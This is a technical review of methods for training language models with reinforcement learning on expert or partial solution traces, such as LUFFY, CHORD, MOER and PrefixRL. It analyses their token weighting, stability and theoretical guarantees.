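BEPA, Wang and colleagues' method, still inserts a solution only when all the model's attempts at a task fail, but the solution comes from the model instead of the expert. GPT-4o condenses each expert record into a short plan, which the model, before training, follows to attempt the task. It succeeded on 88 of 115 tasks, and those attempts are stored as traces. During training, the inserted traces are paired with the task without the plan. Whenever the model solves a task unaided during training, one of its new successful attempts replaces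 the stored trace for that task.

Each half of BEPA did better on held-out tasks than inserting the converted expert records. The self-executed plans alone gave 5.0%, and replacing old traces with new successes gave 7.5%. For these agents, results depended more on who wrote the trace than on when the trainer inserted it.

### A handful of traces at the start

Expert traces may also help teach a habit, and a few could be enough for that. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to answer questions that require several searches. With few rollouts per question, such agents tend to stop searching and answer from memory, because almost none of their searches lead to a reward.

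DAVID-GRPO first trains the agent for 50 steps on just four questions. Each group in these steps combines one expert trajectory with the agent's own attempts, and the method computes advantages across the whole group. The remaining 215 steps use other questions and no expert text. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 22.6% exactly correct answers on six benchmarks, compared with 11.9% for the best alternative with the same number of rollouts. It also made about three searches per question, while the alternatives made at most about one.

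The four traces can't account for all of these results, because the method also rewards the agent for finding relevant documents and restarts promising attempts from the last useful search. Han and colleagues report that when only the final answer was rewarded, small agents stopped searching despite the seeding. They also found that mixing the four traces into groups worked better than fine-tuning on them. Seeding seems a sensible way to show a model a procedure it rarely tries, but it is less promising for unrelated olympiad problems, which may each need a different idea.

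### Expert help at uncertain tokens

A complete trace also contains many tokens that have little to do with solving the problem, such as the expert's favorite connecting phrases. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bring in the expert mainly where the model is uncertain. Their method, MENTOR, generates some rollouts from a mixture of the two models' next-token probabilities:

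$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-w_t)\,\pi_\theta+w_t\,\pi^*,\qquad w_t=\min\!\left(1,\frac{H_t}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's own probabilities at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a threshold taken from the entropies in the batch. When the model is nearly certain, $w_t$ is close to zero and the model chooses the token. When $H_t$ is at or above $\gamma$, the expert alone chooses it.

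This requires an expert that shares the model's vocabulary and runs throughout training, whereas LUFFY can use downloaded text. To reduce the overhead, the model drafts several tokens at a time and the expert evaluates them in parallel, without changing the mixture's probabilities.

MENTOR also scores these rollouts differently. The model's own attempts form a separate group with their own mean. A mixed rollout gets an advantage of

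$$\alpha\cdot\max(0,\;R-\operatorname{mean}(\text{own rewards})),$$

with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the model's own attempts fail, a successful mixed rollout gets $\alpha$, and if five of seven succeed, it gets $0.29\alpha$. A failed mixed rollout gets zero, so the model isn't punished for the expert's unsuccessful suggestions. The trainer lowers $\alpha$ over time, so expert influence fades on a schedule even for problems that the model still fails.

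On nine benchmarks, six of them mathematical, MENTOR averaged 46.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 42.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues also reran LUFFY, which averaged 42.8%. On the six mathematical benchmarks, LUFFY beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led by 0.9 points.

This tie suggests that LUFFY's 4.6-point gain may not carry over to other set-ups. Jiang and colleagues used a general-purpose starting model and 8,889 problems of moderate difficulty, which may have left less for an expert to add. Their ordinary baseline also included the higher clipping limit from *DAPO*. Researchers also seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. LUFFY did raise pass@32 above the starting model's level, while ordinary training left it flat or lowered it, so the traces may have widened the range of solutions without improving the typical attempt.

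Jiang and colleagues also counted characteristic words in 500 solutions from each trained model. LUFFY's model used "okay" and "wait" far more than MENTOR's, which had mainly picked up words such as "verify" and "check". Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but these are consistent with the high overlap between LUFFY's solutions and DeepSeek-R1's.

### When the expert's style does not fit

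In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added the complete expert solution as an extra rollout for every problem while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Accuracy was noticeably higher than with ordinary GRPO, but lower than with their own method, which supplies only a solution prefix. They suspect that the large expert model's reasoning is too different from the small model's to imitate well.

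The same work illustrates this with a simplified model. A student has to walk from position 0 to position $K$ and can move only one position at a time, while the expert's route jumps two or more. The student can't make any of the expert's moves, so it learns nothing from copying the route. Real traces are never quite this useless, because a language model gives every token some probability. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 1,000 difficult problems, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 49.4% to 40.8%.

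A style mismatch may also explain why LUFFY's training became unstable when Qu and colleagues ran it on human solutions. Imitating a brief human proof could push the model to drop the checking it relies on and state conclusions it can't yet derive.

The difficulty of the problems could matter just as much. At the untrained model's 0.57% success rate on Qu and colleagues' hard set, seven attempts would all fail at least 96% of the time, so in nearly every group the human solution would be the only success and would get the full advantage of 0.875. LUFFY's broader training set presumably included many problems that the model could solve, which limited the pressure to imitate.

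Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording is only part of the problem. In the raw Agent S2 records for 19 tasks, 58% of tokens had a probability below 0.2 under the starting model. Converting the records lowered this share to 32%, close to the 27% in the model's own attempts, yet training on them still hurt performance on held-out tasks. A direct test for mathematics would be to rewrite the same human solutions in the model's own style, fill in every missing step, and train on the same hard problems again.

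## Weighting text the model did not write

An advantage applies to a whole solution, but the update works token by token, so the trainer has to decide how much each expert token counts. For the model's own tokens, GRPO scales each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the version of the model that generated it. No earlier version of the model generated the expert trace, so the trainer has to choose another denominator. That choice determines whether the model learns mainly from phrases it would have written anyway or from steps that are new to it.

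### Correcting for a different author

Suppose a model answers a problem with either A, which is correct and earns a reward of 1, or B, which is wrong and earns 0. The model answers A 10% of the time, and an expert answers A 80% of the time. The model's expected reward is 0.1, but averaging the rewards of the expert's answers gives the expert's expected reward, 0.8.

Importance weighting recovers the model's value from the expert's answers. It multiplies each reward by an importance weight, which is the probability of the answer under the model divided by its probability under the expert. The weight is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for A and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for B, so the average becomes

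$$0.8\times 0.125\times 1+0.2\times 4.5\times 0=0.1.$$

This works for any set of answers because the expert's probability cancels:

$$\sum_y \pi_\phi(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\phi(y)}\,R(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\pi_\phi$ is the expert. The expert must have some chance of giving every answer that could earn the model a reward, or the sum will miss part of the model's expected reward.

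A written solution is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. Its importance weight is therefore also a product:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}.$$

Small differences in token probability compound over a long solution. If the model gives each token 99% of the probability the expert gives it, a solution of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. With 6,000 tokens, the weight is about $10^{-26}$. The weights must average 1 over all the solutions the expert might write, so if most are this small, a few must be very large.

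Such an average is nearly useless in practice. If the token ratios varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the weight of a 1,000-token solution, which is the product of 1,000 ratios, would have a variance of $1.01^{1000}-1$, or about 21,000. By a common rule of thumb, a trainer would then need about 21,000 expert solutions to estimate as precisely as it could from one attempt by the model itself, and LUFFY has one expert solution per problem.

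Exact weighting would also defeat the purpose of using an expert. Averaged over many solutions, it gives the same gradient as the model's own attempts, and that gradient is close to zero on problems the model almost never solves. Any method that learns quickly from expert traces therefore cannot use the exact weight.

### Weighting one token at a time

Methods usually weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product of the ratios for the whole solution. This keeps the weights in a manageable range but introduces bias, because each token's weight leaves out the ratios of the tokens before and after it.

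For example, suppose the expert always writes the same two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.5. The exact weight for both tokens is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Per-token weighting uses only each token's own probability and leaves out the other's, so it gives the first token a weight of 0.1, twice the exact value, and the second a weight of 0.5, ten times the exact value.

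Ordinary GRPO has the same bias, but it does little harm there because the ratios stay close to 1. With expert text, the bias can be large. It is also partly desirable, since the second token gets a useful update even though the model seldom reaches it unaided.

### Three choices of denominator

If $p$ is the model's current probability for an expert token, $d$ is the denominator and $A$ is the advantage, the token adds $A\,p/d$ to the objective. Since $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, the gradient of this term is

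$$\frac{A}{d}\,\nabla p=A\,\frac{p}{d}\,\nabla\log p.$$

Supervised fine-tuning follows $\nabla\log p$ with a weight of 1 for every token, so a method departs from fine-tuning to the extent that its factor $p/d$ differs from 1. The table gives this factor for two tokens, one unlikely under the model and one likely.

| Denominator | Factor $p/d$ | Model 0.01, expert 0.5 | Model 0.9, expert 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
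| Expert's true probability | $p$ divided by the expert's probability | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The constant 1 | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Model's own old probability | 1 at the first step | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expert's true probability is the textbook choice, but trainers rarely have it. Downloaded solutions usually come without token probabilities, and recomputing them means running the expert model on the whole data set. Even then, the expert and the model being trained often split the same text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Solutions written by humans have no token probabilities.

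In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues set the denominator of the importance ratio to 1, so they can use text from any source without computing its probability under that source. The ratio is then the trained model's own probability for the token, which cannot exceed 1. They also drop clipping for expert tokens, but this makes no practical difference. A correct trace never has a negative advantage, and when the advantage is positive, only the upper clipping limit matters. That limit is above 1, so the ratio would never reach it. With or without clipping, only the step size limits how much one batch can change an expert token's probability.

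Han and colleagues use the model's own old probability in DAVID-GRPO, their method for search agents. Their ratio includes an extra correction for the gap between the expert and the model, but they set it to 1, so the update treats the expert's text as if the model had written it. At the first step on a batch, the gradient is the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the advantage. On later steps, clipping limits the update, as it does for the model's own text.

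Experiments by Han and colleagues fit this near-equivalence. When they trained on only the four expert trajectories, fine-tuning matched or beat off-policy reinforcement learning. Training on groups that also included the agent's own attempts worked better than either, so the benefit probably came mainly from comparing the expert trajectories with failed attempts, though four trajectories are too few to confirm this.

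### Why unlikely tokens barely count

With a denominator of 1, the factor is $p$. A token with probability 0.9 therefore counts 90 times as much as one with probability 0.01, even though the model is more likely to have something to learn from the second.

Consider a trace of 100 tokens in which the model gives 90 tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of 0.01. If each token is weighted by its probability, the likely tokens have a total weight of 81 and the unlikely ones a total weight of 0.1. The unlikely tokens therefore get 0.12% of the weight, compared with 10% in fine-tuning.

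This imbalance helps explain why mixed-policy GRPO lost entropy faster than ordinary training. Most of the update raises the probability of tokens that are already likely and lowers the probability of their alternatives. The model matches the expert better where the two already mostly agreed, while its own attempts become more alike.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, found the same effect with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when they added a fine-tuning loss on expert text to ordinary reinforcement learning. Multiplying each token's loss by $p$ made entropy collapse compared with reinforcement learning alone. Entropy rose sharply when they left the weight at 1, which they took as a sign that the expert text was disrupting the model's established patterns. Both changes appeared within the first 50 steps.

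### Policy shaping

Yan and colleagues' solution is policy shaping. It replaces the expert token's ratio, which is $p$ when the denominator is 1, with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.1}.$$

This function rises steeply while $p$ is small and then flattens. Its slope is $f'(p)=0.1/(p+0.1)^2$, so the gradient of the shaped term is

$$A\,f'(p)\,\nabla p=A\,\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}\,\nabla\log p.$$

| Weight on $\nabla\log p$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.9$ |
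|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator of 1, no shaping | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With policy shaping | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy shaping increases the weight of tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces the weight of more likely ones. The weight is highest at $p=0.1$. In the 100-token example, the share of the ten unlikely tokens rises from 0.12% to about 9%, almost the same as in fine-tuning. Over much of the range, then, policy shaping resembles fine-tuning at about a tenth of its strength, with extra weight on moderately unlikely tokens. It still gives very little weight to extremely unlikely tokens, about 0.01 at a probability of 0.001.

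Yan and colleagues explain the change through logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit has little effect on its probability $p$ when $p$ is already close to 1, so the gradient with respect to that logit includes a factor of $1-p$. Without shaping, this gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and is greatest at a probability of 0.5. Shaping moves the peak to about 0.08.

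In ordinary reinforcement learning, entropy fell almost to zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's entropy stayed higher throughout and sometimes rose. Shaping improved results on all six mathematics benchmarks, for an overall gain of 3.4 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 19.4 to 27.4.

The constant 0.1 also matters, since Yan and colleagues found that 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 all did notably worse. A larger constant makes the weighting more like the unshaped version, and a smaller one moves the peak towards rarer tokens. The best score in this comparison matches LUFFY's reported benchmark average, so the team appears to have chosen the constant on the benchmarks used for the final evaluation. If so, the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

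Yan and colleagues also found that shaping made ordinary reinforcement learning worse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the extra learning has to come from the expert. The ratio for the model's own tokens starts at 1, whether a token is likely or not. If they applied the same function to that ratio, it would have multiplied every token's gradient by about 0.083 at the first step, without favoring unlikely tokens.

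### What LUFFY's convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues also prove that after $K$ updates of mixed-policy GRPO, the smallest expected squared gradient norm reached during training is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$. This convergence result means that training eventually comes close to a stationary point, where a small change in the weights makes almost no difference to the objective.

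The theorem's guarantee of convergence to a stationary point of expected reward is weak here, because a model that never solves any of its training problems is already at, or extremely close to, such a point. The theorem can therefore hold even if the model learns nothing, which is the problem that expert traces are supposed to solve.

The guarantee also assumes that clipping keeps the importance weights between two positive limits. The constant in its bound depends on the ratio of those limits. With weights from 0.001 to 1, the same guarantee takes 1,000 times as many updates as with equal weights. But LUFFY doesn't clip the weights of expert tokens. Their denominator is 1, so they can't exceed 1, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

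Another gap in the proof is that it takes the weight outside the average over samples, which is valid only if the weight is uncorrelated with the gradient it multiplies. Suppose one sample pushes a parameter up by 1 with a weight of 0.01, and another pushes it down by 0.5 with a weight of 0.9. The unweighted average is +0.25, but the weighted average is −0.22, so the update goes in the opposite direction. In LUFFY the weight is the probability of the text itself, so there is no reason to expect it to be uncorrelated with the gradient.

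Yan and colleagues write that the guarantees hold for any well-defined expert distribution, and that setting the expert's token probabilities to 1 preserves them. But an expert that gives every token in its trace a probability of 1 would write exactly that solution every time. Its traces would contain no information about the reward the model earns from other solutions, so importance weighting could not use them to recover the model's expected reward.

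Apart from the advantage, the unshaped objective for a correct trace is the sum of the trace's token probabilities. This sum is the expected number of tokens the model would guess correctly if it guessed each one from the expert's text before it. That is a reasonable target for imitation, but it isn't expected reward. For example, if a trace has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, raising the first to 1 or the second to 0.11 increases the sum equally, from 0.91 to 1.01. But the first change raises the probability that the model writes the whole trace from 0.009 to only 0.01, while the second raises it to 0.099.

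The same work argues informally that shaping also reduces the variance of the weights. The argument assumes that the weights average 1, but probabilities used as weights cannot exceed 1 and usually average less. It also approximates the shaping function around a weight of 1, where the curve is nearly flat. Unlikely tokens have weights near zero, where the slope is 10, so shaping enlarges small differences between their weights. The experiments are better evidence for policy shaping than either piece of theory.

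### Instability with the model's own rare solutions

Expert text differs from a model's own text in both style and probability, so it's hard to tell which difference causes trouble in training. Setlur and colleagues removed most of the difference in style by using the base model's own rare solutions as traces. To compare against PrefixRL, they trained a model with importance-weighted reinforcement learning and added the stored trace to the update whenever all the model's new attempts at a problem had failed.

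Setlur and colleagues rejected the exact whole-sequence weight because its variance was too high, and used clipped per-token weights instead. Training still became unstable. The gradient varied much more from batch to batch than in ordinary reinforcement learning, then spiked in size, and the training reward collapsed. They argue that forcing updates on text the model was unlikely to write leads the model to memorize it.

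Some token weights were as small as 0.001, which kept the average gradient modest until the spike. Setlur and colleagues attribute these small weights to the traces being unlikely under the model. That can't be the full explanation if they divided by the base model's probabilities, because each ratio would start at 1, however unlikely the token. The weights could become that small only after training had made those tokens much less likely.

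This result is evidence against the idea that familiar wording is enough to make off-policy text safe. Setlur and colleagues tested a standard correction without policy shaping, as a baseline for a method that avoids updating on the stored text, so the result doesn't show that every weighting fails.

### Later weightings: CHORD and MOER

Zhang, Xie and colleagues drew a different lesson from the entropy problem than LUFFY's designers had. In their method, CHORD, the weight on an expert token is

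$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.01, and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. It is greatest at 0.5, where the model is most uncertain whether to write the token. CHORD therefore reduces the influence of tokens the model already knows, as LUFFY does, but also keeps the influence of very unlikely tokens low, because Zhang and colleagues consider those disruptive.

A simpler version, tested for comparison, gives all expert tokens the same weight and reduces the expert's overall influence from 0.9 to 0.05 during the first 200 steps. Both versions started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 5,000 expert solutions and 20,000 other problems.

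| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 tokens |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | not reported |
| CHORD, equal weights that decline | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 tokens |
| CHORD, weight $p(1-p)$ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 tokens |

The two CHORD versions scored about the same on the competition exams, but the one with token weights did much better on MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge. This may be because the model trained with equal weights had apparently copied the expert's whole writing style. Its responses were almost as long as those of the expert, DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 6,132 tokens. Token weighting let the model learn from the expert without copying its style so closely.

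When all tokens had equal weight and the strength was fixed at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02, the training reward stayed below that of the declining schedule, and even 0.02 gave no real improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. With token weights, a fixed strength of 0.1 was enough. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that $p(1-p)$ is the best function for every model and task.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, compared several such weightings and concluded that all of them are softened forms of fine-tuning. Their own weight is

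$$0.2\times\frac{p}{\max(p,\,0.1)}.$$

When the probability $p$ is above 0.1, this is fine-tuning at a fifth of its usual strength, multiplied by the advantage. Below 0.1, the weight falls in proportion to $p$. MOER also changes the text that receives this weight. It gives the model the opening of an expert trace, lets it write the rest, and shortens the opening during training. If the completed solution is wrong, MOER uses the full expert trace instead.

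The expert weighting applies to both the opening and the model's completion. Zhong and colleagues argue that the completion is also off-policy, because the opening brings the model to a point it would seldom reach on its own. Tokens in the completions had a lower average probability than those in unaided attempts. When they used the ordinary GRPO loss for completions instead, solutions became much too long late in training, although the final mathematics score was only slightly lower, at 48.9 compared with 49.1.

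To isolate the effect of the weighting, Zhong and colleagues replaced only the loss on text the model did not write and kept the rest of MOER. One replacement came from Prefix-RFT, which trains on only the 20% of expert tokens where the model's entropy is highest.

| Loss on expert text | Weight at $p=0.01$, 0.1 and 0.9 | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOER | 0.02, 0.2, 0.2 | 49.1 | 59.0 |
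| CHORD | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| LUFFY | 0.083, 0.25, 0.09 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 1 for the selected fifth, 0 for the rest | 46.9 | 57.1 |

The three smooth functions produce mathematics scores within a point of each other, even though LUFFY gives a token with probability 0.01 about eight times the weight that CHORD does. If a method avoids the extremes, the exact curve seems to matter less than its inventors suggest. The Prefix-RFT loss made entropy collapse, while LUFFY's kept it high.

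Comparisons between complete methods are harder to interpret. In Zhong and colleagues' rerun on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CHORD scored 45.2 in mathematics, below the 45.5 they list for ordinary reinforcement learning. MOER scored 48.9 with CHORD's loss, so most of the difference between CHORD and MOER must come from other parts of the methods. Their rerun of LUFFY scored 48.4, while Yan and colleagues reported 50.1. MOER's 0.7-point lead over the LUFFY rerun is smaller than the 1.7-point gap between the two LUFFY results.

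The case for MOER rests more on stability. LUFFY doesn't clip the model's own tokens, so a token whose probability has changed a lot since the rollout can get a very large ratio, and each further update step on the same batch makes this worse. When Zhong and colleagues raised the number of steps per batch from two to four, LUFFY collapsed midway through training, while MOER remained stable. LUFFY also collapsed midway on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, where its mathematics score was 44.8 and MOER's was 45.9.

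On the 7B version of that model, LUFFY scored only 2.7% on ARC-c and 1.0% on GPQA, two multiple-choice science tests, but 60.7% on MMLU-Pro. Random guessing would score higher on the first two, so the model may have stopped giving answers in a form the checker could read. This failure was not visible in the mathematics average, which was 41.5.

### What to monitor

Entropy is best compared with a run on the same problems without expert text, because ordinary training also reduces entropy. A faster fall than in that run suggests that likely expert tokens have too much weight. A sharp early rise suggests that unlikely ones do, while a mid-training rise with falling reward is more typical of the collapse that Zhong and colleagues saw without clipping. High entropy isn't a goal in itself. In Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment, LUFFY ended with an entropy of 0.453 and solved 33.8% of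 the test problems, while MOER had an entropy of 0.246 and solved 38.3%.

A trainer can also record the probabilities of the expert tokens in each batch, and the share of the total weight that falls on tokens with a probability below 0.1. If that share is a fraction of a percent, the model is learning very little from the unfamiliar parts of the trace. The size of the gradient is worth plotting on the same chart, since it spiked when Setlur and colleagues' run collapsed.

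The clipped share is the fraction of tokens for which the clipping limits stop the update. If expert traces increase this share, as they did in LUFFY, raising the upper limit slightly or taking fewer steps per batch seems a safer first response than removing the limits, given the later collapses. Zhong and colleagues got their best results with an upper limit of 1.24 times the old probability. The standard 1.2 led to entropy collapse, and much higher limits made training unstable.

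Solution length shows how closely the model is copying the expert. Some growth is normal when the expert writes long solutions, but growth past the expert's length is a warning sign. Yan and colleagues saw this when they simply added a fine-tuning loss to reinforcement learning. Reading a few of the longest solutions also helps. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a fine-tuned model's solution to a geometry problem runs past 8,192 tokens and breaks down into repetitions of "diagon".

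## Starting the model's attempt from part of a solution

Most problems with expert traces come from updating the model on text it did not write. A trainer can avoid these problems by supplying only the opening of a correct solution, letting the model write the rest, and updating only on the model's part. The trainer then has to choose how much of the solution to supply. Some methods also train on the opening.

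### The common procedure

The trainer cuts a correct solution $z$ to a problem $x$ after its first $h$ tokens and gives the model the problem together with this prefix. The model writes a group of continuations, and the checker grades their final answers. Each continuation gets an advantage relative to the other attempts from the same prefix. Most methods then mask the prefix, which means that they leave its tokens out of the update. For a continuation $y$ with advantage $A$, the gradient at the first step on a batch is proportional to

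$$A\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,z_{1:h},\,y_{<t}),$$

where the sum covers only the tokens of the continuation. The prefix appears to the right of the bar, as context, so training changes how the model continues from it without directly making it more probable. The model wrote every token in the sum, so the importance ratio starts at 1 and the trainer needs no special weighting.

In POPE, Qu and colleagues put the problem and the prefix in the prompt and tell the model to study the partial solution, identify the steps it already contains and finish it. Half of the prompts for hard problems include a prefix, and the rest contain only the problem. Each problem keeps the same prefix for the whole run.

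PrefixRL uses one correct solution per problem, usually the base model's own. Setlur and colleagues cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. With 1,000 problems, this gives 3,000 prompts with a prefix and 1,000 without.

Attempts from a prefix also take less compute, because the model writes only the remainder. If each continuation were as long as the part of the solution it replaced, the average PrefixRL attempt would be 55% as long as an unguided one. Setlur and colleagues found that PrefixRL used less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary training, probably because correct solutions tend to be shorter than failed ones.

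### A problem with eight steps

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and one wrong step makes the attempt fail. Unguided, the model succeeds with probability $0.3^8$, or about 0.00007, so it needs about 15,000 attempts on average to succeed once. If the trainer supplies the first six steps, the probability rises to $0.3^2=0.09$, and a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-0.91^8$, or about 53%.

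Training on those groups can improve the model's accuracy on the last two steps. Once the model gets each of them right 90% of the time, the trainer can shorten the prefix to four steps. The model then succeeds with probability $0.3^2\times0.9^2$, or about 7%. Without the earlier training, it would have succeeded from a four-step prefix only 0.8% of the time. The table shows the prefix shrinking until the model starts from the problem alone, with a success probability of 0.9 on each learned step.

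| Steps supplied | Steps already learned | Success per attempt | Groups of eight with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.007% | 0.05% |
| 6 | None | 9% | 53% |
| 4 | The last two | 7.3% | 45% |
| 2 | The last four | 5.9% | 39% |
| 0 | The last six | 4.8% | 32% |

Shortening the prefix too quickly would stop the learning. If the trainer removed it entirely as soon as the model had learned the last two steps, the model would succeed in 0.06% of attempts, and only about one group in 200 would contain a success.

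BREAD (Zhang et al.) applies the same reasoning to a problem with $T$ steps that each succeed with probability $\varepsilon$. A whole attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon^T$, but a model that learns one step at a time, starting from the last, needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to find each step. In the example, that is 3.3 attempts per step, or about 27 in total, if the model no longer makes mistakes on the steps it has learned.

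Real problems are less regular. Setlur and colleagues plotted success against prefix length for five problems and found that it stayed near zero until the prefix contained a key idea, then jumped. Suppose a model gets the third step of an eight-step solution right 0.1% of the time and each of the other steps right 95% of the time. It will solve the problem less than 0.1% of the time when given the first two steps, and 77% of the time when given the first three. Moving the start back from three steps to two therefore lowers the success rate again, however well the model has learned the last five steps. The model can get past this point only if training on the later steps also makes the third step more likely.

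The example also treats every mistake as final. A reasoning model can notice an error and go back, so it may recover from a bad step or revisit part of the solution that the prefix already covered.

### Masking the prefix or training on it

Masking keeps the update stable. PrefixRL's gradients were larger on average than those of ordinary reinforcement learning and varied less from batch to batch, while the importance-weighted run that trained on the stored solutions became unstable. But masking also means that no update directly teaches the model to write the prefix, even though it has to reach a useful starting point by itself at test time.

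Training on the prefix addresses this directly, but it brings back off-policy text. Prefix-RFT, a 2025 method by Huang, Cheng and colleagues, trains on the prefix tokens with the highest entropy, and MOER trains on the prefix with a softened fine-tuning weight.

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) weights each prefix token by how close its entropy is to the average entropy over the model's continuation. A token whose entropy equals this average gets a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.71 at 0.75 or 1.5 times the average, and to zero below half or above twice the average. Like LUFFY, the method sets the denominator of the probability ratio to 1, so the update multiplies this weight by the model's probability for the token. If the attempt's advantage is zero or negative, the prefix tokens get zero weight, so that a wrong continuation doesn't make a correct prefix less likely.

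Most experiments with ADHint used models that reason about images as well as text. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method averaged 58.6% on six benchmarks with one attempt per problem, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. Without the entropy weights, the average fell to 57.0%, the model's entropy collapsed, and its unguided answers quickly grew as long as the guided ones. Without the rule for unsuccessful attempts, the average was 57.6%.

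These results show that training on every prefix token can do harm, but they don't show that training on a selection of tokens works better than masking them all. Zhang and colleagues found that the model learned too little from the prefixes when the entropy range was too narrow. Because a narrower range is closer to masking, this is some evidence for training on part of the prefix. But it comes from one method, and other parts of that method's design may depend on this choice.

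### Scoring guided and unguided attempts together

Masking also doesn't determine which attempts a trainer should compare. POPE and PrefixRL treat a problem with a prefix and the same problem without one as separate prompts, each with its own group of attempts and mean reward. Some other methods pool both kinds of attempt into one group.

Suppose four unguided attempts fail and four guided attempts succeed. If they are in separate groups, every advantage is zero. In one pooled group, the mean reward is 0.5, so each unguided attempt gets an advantage of −0.5 and each guided one gets +0.5. Pooling gives a learning signal, but it mostly reflects which attempts had help. When Zhang and colleagues tried pooling in their ADHint experiments, the reward on guided attempts rose while the reward on unguided attempts collapsed.

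ADHint keeps the pooled group but rescales its advantages. It multiplies a positive advantage by the ratio of the group's mean reward to the mean reward of attempts of the same kind (guided or unguided), and a negative advantage by the inverse of that ratio. If one of four unguided attempts and three of four guided attempts succeed, the standard advantages are +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the rescaling changes them as follows.

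| Attempt | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | +2 | −0.5 |
| Guided | +0.67 | −1.5 |

An unguided success now counts three times as much as a guided one. If all unguided attempts fail, their rescaled advantages are zero, so these attempts don't change the model.

Replacing this rule with ordinary pooling lowered the benchmark average by 0.9 points, to 57.7%. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with a collapse in which the model can no longer reason without a prefix, unless the score comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Keeping separate groups is simpler and avoids the problem.

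### What PrefixRL's theorems assume

Setlur and colleagues prove that training mostly on prefixed problems doesn't change what the model is optimizing for, under two assumptions. Every stored solution must be correct, and the model must be able to represent an optimal policy that writes exactly the stored solution to each problem. They call such solutions realizable.

PrefixRL maximizes the total expected reward on problems with and without prefixes. The policy in the assumption earns full reward on both, so any policy that maximizes the total must earn it too. Such a policy is therefore optimal on the problems without prefixes, which is the consistency theorem.

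If no such policy exists, the two parts of the total can conflict. Suppose the model can represent only two policies. Policy A solves 60% of the problems without a prefix and 70% with one, and policy B solves 50% without a prefix and 100% with one. With equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes, B has the higher total, 1.5 against 1.3, although A is better without a prefix. The theorem also describes only the best policy, which training may never reach.

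A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable success rate on the unguided problems:

$$\text{shortfall}\le C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

$\mu$ is the policy that writes the stored solutions, $\pi_0$ is the base model, and KL measures how unlikely $\mu$'s text is under the base model. $T$ is the number of updates, and $N$ is the number of continuations each update uses to train a critic, a separate predictor of reward. $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate critics, and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Quadrupling both $T$ and $N$ roughly halves it.

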